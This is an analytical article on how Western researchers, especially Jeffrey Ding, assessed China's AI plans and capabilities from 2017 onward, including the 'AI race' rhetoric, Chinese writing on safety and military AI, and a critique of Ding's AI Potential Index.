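# Western analysis of China's AI ambitions in 2018: Jeffrey Ding's report, the ChinAI newsletter and the "AI race" debate

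## China's 2017 AI plan and the alarm it caused in the West

In March 2018 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford published Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report on what China wanted from artificial intelligence and how close it was to getting it. Ding drew on his own translations of Chinese policy texts, figures comparing China with other countries, and conversations with people who had consulted for Chinese companies and institutions. The same year he began ChinAI, a newsletter of translated Chinese writing about AI. At the time, officials, investors and researchers in the United States and Britain were arguing over whether America and China were in an "AI race". That argument grew out of a Chinese government plan of July 2017, and the usual account of the plan begins with a Go match the year before.

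### AlphaGo and the State Council plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go master Lee Sedol. Go is an ancient Chinese game, and people in China paid close attention. Ding cites a count of queries on Baidu, the main Chinese search engine, in which searches for "artificial intelligence" had their biggest spike of 2016 right after the match. In April military thinkers, some from the Central Military Commission, held a workshop on what the result meant for command and decision-making in war. In May 2017 Google brought AlphaGo to China, where it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, and the authorities blocked live video of the event at the last minute. (Ding's report puts this second match a year too early.)

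The phrase "Sputnik moment" entered the discussion through Paul Mozur's New York Times report on the plan, which survives in a close reprint, AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017). The phrase refers to 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and shocked the United States into a national effort in science and space. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told Mozur that Lee's defeat had a profound effect on Chinese politicians. Mozur paraphrased them as calling it "a sort of Sputnik moment" that opened the way for new funding. Quartz, summarising the interview, noted that the Times did not name the professors.

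The much-repeated claim that the match caused the plan rests on a reporter's paraphrase of two anonymous advisers. It is plausible, and the search figures and the military workshop fit it, but they show only that the match drew attention. Chinese ministries already had AI plans before July 2017. American policy may also have influenced the plan. The Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI in October 2016, and Ding mentions analysts who saw enough similarities to suspect that the Chinese drafters knew those reports well.

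The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017. A group of China specialists soon translated the whole plan into English, and their *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) became the version that Western readers could check. The State Council opened by calling AI "a new focus of international competition" and "a new engine of economic development". It also expected AI to help maintain "social stability", warned of risks to jobs and privacy, and asked for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. It said China ranked second in the world for papers and patents, but acknowledged that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

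The goals came in three steps, each with a target for the size of the industry. The dollar figures are Ding's conversions.

| By | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with globally advanced levels | over RMB 150 billion ($22.5 billion) | over RMB 1 trillion |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | over RMB 400 billion ($60.3 billion) | over RMB 5 trillion |
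| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | over RMB 1 trillion ($150.8 billion) | over RMB 10 trillion |

The boundary between the core and related industries in the two money columns is unclear. Drawing on an earlier Chinese plan, Ding interprets the core industry as general-purpose work such as deep learning research, chips, sensors and computer vision. He counts smart cars, wearable devices and robots as related industries.

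It is also not obvious what the amounts measure. Creemers and colleagues wrote of the industry's "scale", and other English accounts of its "market size". Ding preferred "gross output", which means everything an industry sells, both to final users and to other industries as an input. If a firm sells speech-recognition software to a phone maker for RMB 10 million, and the phone maker sells the finished phones to the public for RMB 50 million, the two firms' gross output is RMB 60 million, although the economy has produced only RMB 50 million of final goods. Gross output is therefore higher than GDP, and a Chinese gross-output target may not be comparable with a market forecast made on another basis.

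To judge how ambitious the first target was, Ding used estimates from iiMedia Research, a market research firm. It put the gross output of China's AI industry at RMB 10 billion in 2016 and expected about RMB 15 billion in 2017. Reaching RMB 150 billion by 2020 would therefore require tenfold growth in three years, or more than doubling every year. Ding acknowledged that this calculation assumes the State Council had roughly the same starting figure in mind.

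The State Council may not have been calling for tenfold growth by 2020. By iiMedia's figures, the industry was growing by 50% a year and would have had to grow by about 115% a year to hit the 2020 target. The State Council's later targets require growth of only about 22% and then 20% a year. It could have wanted a surge followed by much slower growth, but it is at least as likely that it counted a larger industry to begin with, in which case "tenfold" overstates the ambition of the first step. Either way, the plan's goal was to lead the world by 2030.

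### The reaction in America and Britain

Axios published *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) within days of the plan. The article is milder than its headline, and describes a government that aimed to catch up in research by 2020 and to be the leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

The most widely repeated statement came from Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet and of an outside board advising the Pentagon on innovation. On 1 November 2017, Schmidt told a summit held by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that China would have caught up by 2020, would be "better than us" by 2025, and would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. *Beyond The AI Arms Race* (2018), an essay by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding in the magazine Foreign Affairs, quoted these lines as a warning, which is how they read on their own.

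In the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), the three dates are a summary of China's strategy, which Schmidt had just described reading. Schmidt's next remark was that the Chinese government itself had said this. Schmidt gave a personal forecast later, in answer to a question. The American lead would probably last another five years, China would catch up "extremely quickly", and the two would then "possibly" be level. Schmidt found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by that point. Even the same-day press report, Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now* (2017), made the forecast stronger, writing that Schmidt expected China to draw level in about five years and then *pass* America extremely quickly.

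The summary also overstated the plan, though it was fair about the first date. For 2025, the State Council hoped to reach a world-leading level in "some technologies and applications", which is much less than being better than the United States. Its goal for 2030 was to be the primary centre of innovation, which is not obviously the same as dominating the industry. A reader who saw only the quotation would have mistaken a somewhat exaggerated version of China's goals for an American insider's prediction.

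Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, was at the same event. He had been behind the Pentagon's "Third Offset Strategy", an attempt to keep America's military edge through new technology, including AI. Work told Breaking Defense that hearing Schmidt had reminded him of Nikita Khrushchev's "We will bury you". He wanted a response from the highest levels of the federal government, as after Sputnik, because the Pentagon could not manage this alone. One proposal was to give promising AI students a free education in return for service in a reserve corps. When the reporters asked whether the country would make such an effort without a public shock, Work answered, "If we wait for the Sputnik moment, we will be too far behind." By the end of the month, Work's view in CNN (2017) was that the United States already faced one. The metaphor, which in July had described the effect of an American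 program on China, was by November being used for the effect a Chinese plan ought to have on America. A year later, Ignatius (2018) found corporate and government leaders still calling for a Sputnik moment, in the Washington Post column *China's application of AI should be a Sputnik moment for the U.S*.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, cited Chinese competition to argue that regulation should leave American firms room to innovate. In April 2018 two Senate committees questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked which new laws would help and which would not. According to the U.S. Senate record, Zuckerberg favoured simple explanations of how companies use data, full control for users, and room for innovation. He said companies should obtain special consent for sensitive features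 such as face recognition, but American firms had to be able to innovate there "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In case a senator proposed breaking up Facebook, his prepared notes for the hearing included the blunter argument that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies".

In 2026, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treated this testimony as an early case of technology companies using competition with China to hold off regulation. The notes support that reading better than the spoken answer, which also endorsed a consent rule. Schmidt, meanwhile, was asking for more federal research money and for visas for foreign computer scientists, including Iranians, and Work was asking for a national programme. Their view of China may still have been right, but their statements are poor evidence about China, because each of them had a reason to mention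 Chinese competition whatever the Chinese were doing.

In June 2018 the British investor Ian Hogarth predicted in *AI Nationalism* that progress in machine learning would unsettle the international order in three ways: by creating vast businesses while destroying millions of jobs, by enabling new kinds of warfare, and eventually by speeding up science. He thought governments would feel forced to act, with options ranging from paying for research to blocking foreign takeovers to nationalising AI companies, and he expected the more drastic measures to become much more common. In the first half of 2018 France had already begun requiring government approval for foreign takeovers of AI companies, and President Trump had blocked the takeover of the American chip firm Qualcomm. Hogarth worried most about Britain, which had let Google buy DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million.

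Hogarth freely used the term "arms race", but explained that it was mostly a figure of speech for a contest in which the value of what you have depends partly on being ahead of a rival. To a lesser extent, it meant a literal race in weapons and cyberattack. Hogarth predicted this contest but did not welcome it, calling nationalism "a dangerous path" and arguing that AI should eventually become a global public good. Hogarth thanked Ding, among others, and the essay includes a quotation from Ding's report on how far American and Chinese firms were invested in each other.

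Zwetsloot and colleagues, in an essay that was mainly a review of the investor Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers*, reported that "AI arms race" had fewer than 300 Google results before 2016 and more than 50,000 in November 2018. Google's totals may be rough, but error is unlikely to explain an increase of more than 160 times. The count reflects how often people used the phrase, including to deny that there was an arms race. Their own essay, written against arms-race thinking, has the phrase in its title. The count could therefore have risen just as fast if neither government had changed what it was doing.

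### What Ding and his colleagues needed to find out

Ding was well placed to examine the rhetoric. He had trained in Chinese, economics and political science, and his doctorate is from Oxford. At the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), he belonged to the group that studied AI governance. The group's name was still unsettled in 2018. The report's title page has "Centre for the Governance of AI", while FHI's announcement of the report used "Governance of AI Program". The group later became an independent organisation, GovAI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded FHI in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including the risk that some technology might end it, and advanced AI was one of its main concerns.

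People with that worry were thinking less about the face recognition of 2018 than about later systems that might match or exceed human abilities in all areas. A developer who believes a rival is a few months behind has a motive to cut short the testing of such a system, and a government that believes the same has a motive to allow it. Hogarth expected an arms race to bring those systems sooner. Whether anyone could slow down or agree on common safety rules depended a good deal on China's intentions. There was much more room for agreement if Chinese leaders mainly wanted productivity and growth than if they wanted a lead that no other country could ever close. The State Council's plan can be read either way, since the phrases "first-mover advantage" and "safe, reliable, and controllable" appear only a few paragraphs apart.

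The word "race" made this harder to think about because people used it for three different things. An *AI race* is a contest in which at least two states or companies with roughly the same goal each try to reach more capable AI first. An *AI arms race*, strictly, is a contest between states over military AI. The workshop on AlphaGo and military command is relevant to that, but a target for industrial output hardly is. A *race narrative* is the public claim that a race is under way and must be won. Zuckerberg's answer to Hatch and most of the 50,000 search results are part of a race narrative.

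People can talk about an AI race when there isn't one, and that talk can help start one if enough officials act on it. This is why some AI governance researchers came to object to the language. In early 2018, nobody could say with much confidence how accurate the race narrative was. The answer depended on what the Chinese government and Chinese companies wanted from AI, how capable China already was, and whether the two countries were really trying to beat each other to the same goal.

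## Evidence from Chinese texts: Ding's report and the ChinAI newsletter

Ding looked for evidence of China's intentions in what its officials, companies and scholars had published in Chinese. He read government plans, speeches, news reports, the readout of a legal seminar and a book on AI strategy. He then tested four beliefs he thought were common in the West: that China's AI planning began with the State Council plan, that its strategy is top-down and monolithic, that it is winning an AI arms race, and that people there hardly discuss AI ethics and safety.

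Ding rejected all four. He answered the third mostly with an index of AI capability on which China scored about half as high as the United States, although he added that China might define "winning" differently. Documents could provide more evidence about the other three.

### Earlier plans and rival ministries

The dates of earlier policies are enough to disprove the first belief. In 2006 the State Council issued a fifteen-year science plan with sixteen "megaprojects", large state programmes in fields such as chip manufacturing and nuclear reactors. In 2016 four government bodies issued a three-year plan for AI, and the State Council listed AI sixth among 69 major tasks for developing strategic industries. In February 2017 "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" was added to a new list of megaprojects, a status that comes with substantial funding. That June, a month before the State Council's AI plan,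 the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion fund for the AI industry.

The evidence still supports a weaker version of the belief, that AI became a clear national focus in 2017. Much of the earlier planning concerned robots and factory automation, and Ding wrote that the State Council's 2017 plan "definitively" signalled a national focus on AI. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, likewise date the top leadership's close attention to AI from that year.

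Ding began his case against the second belief with how the 2006 plan came about. About 2,000 officials, researchers and managers worked on it. As officials steered it towards megaprojects, scientists objected to bureaucrats having so much control over research. In 2004, a group of prominent scientists attacked the draft in a special issue of Nature.

Ding saw signs of a similar fight over AI. The 2016 plan had put four bodies in charge: the economic planning commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. In the 2017 plan the State Council gave the implementing office to the science ministry and left the other three out. By the time the office opened four months later, 15 offices had a part in the work, including the planning commission. The industry ministry issued its own action plan in December.

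The evidence of rivalry is thin. It consists largely of which names appear in which document, plus a suggestion by a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations that the science ministry was staking a claim. The fifteen offices could reflect infighting or an attempt to coordinate. There is better evidence that ideas travelled upwards and that local governments acted on their own. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, noted that Li Yanhong, the head of Baidu, had been calling for a "China Brain" plan since 2015, and that later policy may partly reflect his lobbying. Ding's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* reported that the academy opened in November 2018 to carry out the city's own AI plan.

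China's AI effort was not "monolithic", but it was partly "top-down" because the central government still had strong influence over companies. In November 2017 the science ministry chose Baidu to lead national work on self-driving cars, Alibaba on smart cities, Tencent on medical imaging and iFlytek on speech. More than 35 technology companies had set up Communist Party committees, and regulators were discussing 1% stakes that would give officials board seats.

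### Chinese writing on AI safety

The State Council had promised the first AI laws and ethical norms by 2025 and a fuller system by 2030, but gave no details. Ding's best evidence that people were thinking about the details was a book published in November 2017. It was written by staff at the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, and at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the industry ministry. One chapter goes through the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines for safe and beneficial AI from a conference in California in January 2017. The book calls for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI.

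CAICT launched the book at a seminar where the speakers disagreed. The dean of Tsinghua University's law school thought people should embrace AI as a trend and not worry about it too much, while the head of an institute for communication law wanted scholars to deal with the legal problems early. Other Chinese researchers were helping to translate *Ethically Aligned Design*, guidance from the engineering association IEEE.

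Ding also reported figures that point the other way. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, was the only one of the more than 150 people at the Asilomar conference who worked at a Chinese institution, and he had left the company by the time Ding wrote. None of the research in the Future of Life Institute's AI safety programme, which funded 37 researchers, took place at a Chinese institution. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed the same institute's open letter against autonomous weapons, three were at Chinese institutions, all at one university in Hong Kong.

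The Future of Life Institute, an American charity, also organised the Asilomar conference. All these figures therefore measure how far Chinese researchers had joined one Western organisation's activities, and there could still have been a lively discussion in Chinese. A chapter, a seminar and a translation project refute the claim that there was almost no discussion, but they don't show how lively it was, how many people took part or whether anyone in power listened.

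The Tencent book also shows mixed motives. Another chapter presents leadership in AI ethics as a way for China to take the "strategic high ground". People with this goal may be glad to discuss safety rules with foreigners but may not want to share control over them.

### Chinese military writing

Kania wrote *Battlefield Singularity* for CNAS, the think tank that had hosted Schmidt's speech. She read Chinese press reports, official plans, articles by military scholars, technical journals and patents, and spoke with academics from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. She found that PLA strategists expected warfare to move from its present "informatized" form to an "intelligentized" one, in which AI would be as basic as information technology is now. Some foresaw a battlefield "singularity", when combat would become too fast for the human mind and commanders would supervise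 machines without taking part in each decision.

These writers borrowed heavily from the United States. They followed the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy closely and studied Deep Green, an American military research programme of the 2000s meant to help commanders by generating and comparing courses of action. Kania found that they said little about legal and ethical limits, although Chinese diplomats had called in December 2016 for international law to regulate fully autonomous weapons.

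Ding and Kania agree that the PLA had no settled view of AI in war, that its thinkers watched America closely, and that outsiders could see only part of what was going on. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent researchers would be, because Ding cites Kania repeatedly and thanks her, and his sentence about the lack of consensus closely follows hers.

Ding and Kania differ in emphasis. Ding held that economic benefit was the main immediate motive for China's AI policy, and that the PLA was one of several influences on it, with the Party making the final decisions. He thought the PLA's work on drone swarms and missiles might serve fairly limited, defensive aims. Kania saw the PLA becoming a "true peer competitor" of the American military. She thought the PLA might gain an advantage from military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology between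 companies and the armed forces. One of her examples was iFlytek, which had held a licence to do business with the PLA since 2014 and which the science ministry was about to pick as its national leader in speech technology. When the same company serves both purposes, the economic and military plans are hard to separate.

So there is textual evidence that Chinese officers thought of AI as a contest with America. It doesn't tell anyone who was ahead.

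### The ChinAI newsletter

ChinAI, Ding's weekly newsletter, let English readers see more of the Chinese material for themselves. In *ChinAI Newsletter*, Ding describes it as a bet that the people who know most about many of these questions are Chinese people writing in Chinese. Most Chinese researchers could read English, and Chinese technology sites translated and analysed big Western AI stories within a day or two, but much less Chinese writing on AI reached English readers.

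Surveillance was an early subject of the newsletter. Issue 10, in May 2018, was about MiningLamp, a data company nicknamed "China's Palantir" that wanted police departments as customers. Ding returned to the company eight years later in *A 10,000-character treatise on China's Palantir?* (2026). The next issue included *Companies involved in expanding China's public security apparatus in Xinjiang*, in which Ding translated articles about firms seeking business in Xinjiang, the western region where the Chinese state has put the Uyghur minority under mass surveillance. The face-recognition startup Megvii had attracted attention at a security fair in the regional capital, Urumqi, in August 2017, and had apparently become an official technical supporter of a police video laboratory. A director at Bitmain, which dominated the market for bitcoin-mining chips and had just released an AI chip, stressed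 the region's strategic importance. The articles on both companies used the official phrase "long-term peace and stability".

Ding warned that it is hard to tell what happens at trade fairs. The articles are good evidence that these companies wanted police work and were happy to advertise it, but they provide little evidence of what the police had installed. Ding later added that camera costs, computing power and the limits of face recognition made it difficult to track people continuously. Still, this issue shows that reading Chinese sources does not always make China look less alarming.

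Ding devoted issue 14, *The Bostrom of China?*, to a long essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Zhao's near-term worries were the dilemmas of self-driving cars, unemployment, people's estrangement from one another, and AI weapons. He also regarded superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, as a threat to humanity's existence.

Zhao proposed minimum conditions for safety. Energy would have to be practically boundless, so that humans and the machines did not compete for it. Engineers would have to build in a kind of bomb that destroyed any system trying to modify its own programming. The world would also need a new politics, which Zhao based on the old Chinese idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven". Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay, and had to ask a professor of political philosophy how well known he was.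 (Very, it turned out.)

A philosopher's essay is weak evidence of what the government thinks, and a lecture to legislators is somewhat better, at least as evidence of what leaders were hearing. In 2018 ChinAI published a partial translation of a lecture to the standing committee of China's national legislature. The translators then completed it for the DigiChina project as Tan's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018).

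After a year Ding drew five lessons in an article that the technology site TechNode republished. The first was the imbalance between the languages. The second was that Westerners consistently overestimated Chinese AI companies. He cited an essay by Li Guofei, who was respected among Chinese investors and had interviewed Tencent insiders. Li found that departments treated customer data as their "private property", so the team behind WeChat's advertising algorithms had no access to the WeChat team's data. Li also found that "pitifully few" engineers worked only on improving algorithms.

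Ding's third lesson was that the government wanted AI for managing society as well as for growth and defence. Security firms were the largest group in one consultancy's list of China's top 100 AI companies. He also argued that American and Chinese AI were hard to separate. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing had trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns, over 500 of whom were working at large Chinese technology companies.

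Finally, Ding wrote that Chinese people cared about AI ethics, including privacy. Besides Zhao's essay, he pointed to Zhou Zhihua, who headed a leading AI laboratory at Nanjing University. Zhou had argued in the journal of his professional society that researchers should stay away from "strong AI", roughly a machine with a mind like ours, even if it is possible. Because he was addressing his colleagues, his article is stronger evidence of Chinese concern about AI ethics than a chapter on foreign principles.

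Some of these lessons have held up better than others. In *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019), The China Project expected four of the five to hold through 2019 but doubted the one about collaboration. At the time, the US government was considering export controls on emerging technologies, and researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory had just been criticized in Congress for writing three papers with a Chinese military university. Li's account of Tencent described one company in 2018. By 2026 Perplexity, an American AI startup, was offering its subscribers a Chinese model.

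### What published texts leave out

A plan shows what its writers wanted, or wanted others to believe they wanted, but it may not be fully funded. The Chinese government launched a national semiconductor fund under a 2014 chip policy. Ding reports that the fund raised more than $20 billion, about a seventh of the $138 billion goal for chip investment nationwide, and the money raised may not all have been spent.

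The gap looks wider still for "government guidance funds", through which local governments and state companies invest in startups and other businesses. In 2016 these funds set out to raise about $500 billion, while Ding puts the government's investment in domestic startups through them at more than $1 billion. The two figures don't cover quite the same thing, but anyone who read only the first would be badly misled.

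Secrecy is harder to correct for. Kania acknowledged that open sources probably missed some research efforts, and that she could not judge how sophisticated the reported systems were. One institute central to the PLA's command systems publishes little about its work, perhaps because it is not allowed to. Her finding that officers wrote little about law and ethics needs the same caution, since they could have discussed both in documents that outsiders cannot read.

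Translators also make mistakes and have to choose between possible wordings. Ding and Kania both summarised the 2016 AI plan, but Ding gives the target market size as "hundreds of billions" of renminbi, while Kania writes that the industry is to total "billions". A reader who does not know Chinese cannot tell which is right. Kania also notes that the word she translates as "intelligentized" could be translated as "smart", and "smart warfare" sounds much less ominous than "intelligentized warfare".

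Ding also chose what to translate. In *Around the Horn (21st episode)*, he describes the ten articles in that type of issue as ones that caught his interest while he was scanning. He is well informed, but he had also set out to correct Western exaggeration, and in the issue on Zhao he said he wanted to dispel the "fiction" that nobody in China discussed AI ethics. In a 2025 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Inside China's AI Strategy*, Ding talked about automating the translations. Automation would save a lot of labour, but someone would still have to decide which articles matter.

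### Reading Chinese AI policy in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers now read Chinese plans in much the same way. Kong and Li (2026), in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, studied the recommendations for China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. They found that AI had gone from supporting the digital economy to being a central driver of modernisation. The government wants to put AI to use in every sector through the "AI+ Initiative", first outlined in 2024.

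In Kong and Li's reading, Chinese planners define AI as a *general-purpose technology*, an economist's term for inventions such as electricity that change many industries. The term is easy to confuse with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at almost any intellectual task. An analyst at the German institute MERICS, introducing a translation of Di's *China's AI Strategy*, wrote that a "messianic pursuit of superintelligence" had become dominant in the United States. If the Chinese government mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals while American companies want superintelligence, the two sides are not clearly racing to the same goal. But a policy of wide use doesn't rule out Chinese companies pursuing AGI, or the state doing so in secret, which published texts would be least likely to reveal.

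Chinese work on safety has become easier to document. In March 2026, Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* covered a new round of AI safety evaluations by CAICT, whose researchers helped write the Tencent book in 2017.

By then Ding was also using the newsletter to make arguments. On 14 May 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a paper with two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has a commanding lead in AI. In the other, China keeps pace and authoritarian governments set the rules. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* that Anthropic regards advanced chips as the critical bottleneck. Anthropic wants stronger efforts to keep them from Chinese laboratories.

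Twelve days later, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (Ding, 2026), in issue 360, disputed seven of the paper's assumptions. The most important was Anthropic's expectation that armed forces would field a new AI capability in "weeks, not years". Ding replied that diffusion, the spread of a technology into wide use after its invention, is slow, citing his research on more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics.

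Ding also denied that China would use AI better than the United States if its models were equally good. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. In a forthcoming paper, he finds that China's military-civil fusion lags well behind American practice, whereas Kania had thought in 2017 that it might give China an advantage. If AI needs ten years or more to affect national power, chip controls look less attractive, because they give China a reason to develop its own chips and the time to do it.

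Hardly any of this comes from Chinese texts, and the history of electricity is better evidence about how fast organisations adopt a technology than about how fast the technology improves. One reader objected that Ding had dismissed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Ding had considered it briefly, citing three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand, and who for a time spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". The cleanup took real time, but better systems may do it themselves. Ding also mocked forecasts for putting AGI "two years away" ever since 2017. The forecast he was criticising had slipped by only one or two years, from 2026 or 2027 to 2028.

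On 1 June the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily published a reply in English, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). It accused Anthropic of straying "outside its lane" by advising Washington on how to contain China. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, on the company's dispute with the Pentagon, translates a Chinese commentator who thought that Anthropic had taken part in America's story of technological competition with China, but that its chief executive's basic fear was of highly capable AI in anyone's hands.

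## Evidence from numbers: how China's AI capacity compared with America's

Chinese texts showed what people in China wanted from AI but not how capable the country already was, so Ding built the AI Potential Index (AIPI), which estimates a country's share of the world's total AI capability on a scale from 0 to 100. China scored 17 and the United States 33.

### Building the index

Ding divided AI progress into four drivers: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. Nobody can count these directly, so he used countable proxies and calculated each country's share of the world total.

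| Driver | Proxy measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor market, 2015 | 4% | 50% |
| | Funding for makers of FPGA chips, 2017 | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| Data | Mobile users, 2016 | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research and algorithms | Number of AI experts | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| | Presentations at the AAAI conference, 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
| Commercial AI sector | Number of AI companies, 2017 | 23% | 42% |
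| | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6% | 43.4% |
| | Equity funding for AI startups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |

He first averaged the proxies within each driver. China's hardware score is the average of 4 and 7.6, or 5.8, and its commercial score is the average of 23, 6.6 and 48, or 25.9. He then averaged the four drivers, giving each the same weight:

- China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17
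- United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 33

Mobile users are the index's only proxy for data, so they make up a quarter of the final score. Startup funding is one of three proxies for the commercial sector and makes up only a twelfth. Ding called the index a first cut and cared more about the relative sizes than the exact numbers.

### What the proxies leave out

The hardware proxies are the weakest. The semiconductor figure covers all kinds of chips, including those in phones and cars. The other proxy, funding for FPGA makers, covers only two companies in each country, so half of each hardware score depends on how much money two firms had raised. FPGAs are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and AI companies mostly used them to run systems they had already trained. Ding wrote that graphics processors (GPUs) were the best option for training, but the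 index has no GPU proxy. Four of the ten leading American chip companies specialised in GPUs, and none of the ten leading Chinese companies did.

Above all, the index does not measure the computing power available for training. Chinese laboratories in 2018 could buy GPUs from the American firm Nvidia, so China could own a much larger share of the world's computing power than the 4% of chips it made. Its small share of chip production mattered mainly if someone stopped those sales.

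Ding did have one count of installed machines: in June 2017, China had 159 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States had 168. He left them out of the AIPI because their link to AI was speculative and the Chinese machines built on Chinese chips had only done scientific work. If supercomputers were the only hardware proxy, the AIPI would be about 24 to 29. That is surely too generous to China, but it shows how much the gap depends on the choice of hardware proxy.

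The number of mobile users doesn't measure data quality or how much data American companies collect abroad. The American figure of 416.7 million is larger than the country's population, so it must count subscriptions. China's percentage also implies a world total of 7.0 billion, while America's implies 7.6 billion, though correcting this hardly changes the index.

The count of research experts gives a new graduate the same weight as the head of a laboratory. Nearly half of the American researchers had more than ten years' experience, compared with a quarter of the Chinese. The conference figures stop in 2015, which Ding acknowledged was a problem in such a fast-moving field. Neither measure covers citations, where the United States and Britain did better than China.

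The commercial score is fragile because its three proxies put China anywhere from 6.6% to 48% of the world total. The following results are calculations from Ding's table, not his own:

| Commercial proxies used | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| All three, as published | 17 | 33 |
| Only 2017 startup funding | 23 | 32 |
| All except 2017 startup funding | 14 | 33 |

One year of venture capital can move China from less than half of the American score to about 70% of it. Ding's sources also disagreed about Chinese firms' share of the world's AI investment. He used the Wuzhen Institute's estimate of 6.6%, but also cited an estimate of 33% from IT Juzi and Tencent's research institute. The United States leads in every version, so it is much safer to conclude that it was ahead than that it was twice as capable as China.

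Another problem with measuring capability as a share of a world total is that one country's score can rise only if another's falls. Ding warned against treating the drivers of AI capability as zero-sum. China was a large market for American chips, and the number of American-backed investments in Chinese AI startups had risen from 5 in 2016 to 20 in 2017.

### How much would data have to matter?

Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, thought China was best placed to exploit AI because data was the "primary means of production". Ding used the index to ask how important data would have to be for China to match America.

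Let data count *w* times as much as each of the other drivers. Without data, China's scores add up to 48.5 and America's to 124.6. The countries are level when 48.5 + 20*w* = 124.6 + 5.5*w*, which gives

*w* = (124.6 − 48.5) / (20 − 5.5) ≈ 5.2

Data would then make up about 64% of the whole index. Ding wrote "over four times", which is true but understates the relative weight. He multiplied the data score by a factor *x*, divided the other scores by *x*, and found that *x* was about 2.29. The relative weight is *x* squared, or about 5.2. He seems to have reasoned that since *x* is more than two, its square is more than four.

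AI experts surveyed about what drives progress disagreed on how much weight each driver should get, so nobody could rule out 5.2, though it does seem high. The test also depends on adding the drivers together, which lets plentiful data make up for missing chips, even though a laboratory with no chips cannot train anything.

### Kai-Fu Lee's case for China

Kai-Fu Lee argued in *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018, that China would soon match or even overtake the United States in developing and deploying AI. Lee had led Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and Google's business in China, and then founded Sinovation Ventures, one of China's biggest venture capital firms, so he knew the industry well and also had a financial stake in it.

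Lee thought two changes in AI favoured China. The first was a move from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. Deep learning, the family of algorithms behind most recent progress, was the one big breakthrough, and the remaining work was to build businesses on it. China had ambitious entrepreneurs and plenty of good engineers to do this. The second was a move from an age of expertise to an age of data. In his view, once a company had enough computing power and engineering talent, the quantity of data determined how good its algorithms were, and China had more internet users than the United States and Europe combined.

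In Ding's terms, Lee was saying that hardware and research would soon make little difference. Averaging only the other two drivers in Ding's table, data and the commercial sector, gives China and the United States the same score of 23. This suggests that Lee and Ding disagreed less about the size of China's advantages than about which ones mattered.

Reviewing the book in Foreign Affairs that November, Zwetsloot and colleagues denied that either change had happened as Lee described. They argued that researchers had laid the foundations of deep learning decades earlier and were still improving it through many small and medium-sized innovations. Laboratories doing basic research would therefore keep moving ahead of companies that only applied it. Lee agreed that America was stronger in basic research.

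On data, they cited Andrew Ng's view that "big data is overhyped", since many problems don't produce enough data to train on. They also noted that Tencent had trouble combining data from its own departments. They objected to Lee's description of China as the "Saudi Arabia of data" because oil can power almost anything, while most data helps only with tasks similar to the one that produced it. Records of what Chinese people read are valuable for recommending news to Chinese readers but probably useless to an air force. But they accepted that China would probably stay strong in face recognition from street cameras.

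They also thought Lee was too impressed by state spending. The national semiconductor fund, which other analysts had cited as a sign of strength, had invested $12 billion since 2014, while Samsung's chip business spent nearly $27 billion on plant and equipment in 2017 alone.

### From a single score to diffusion

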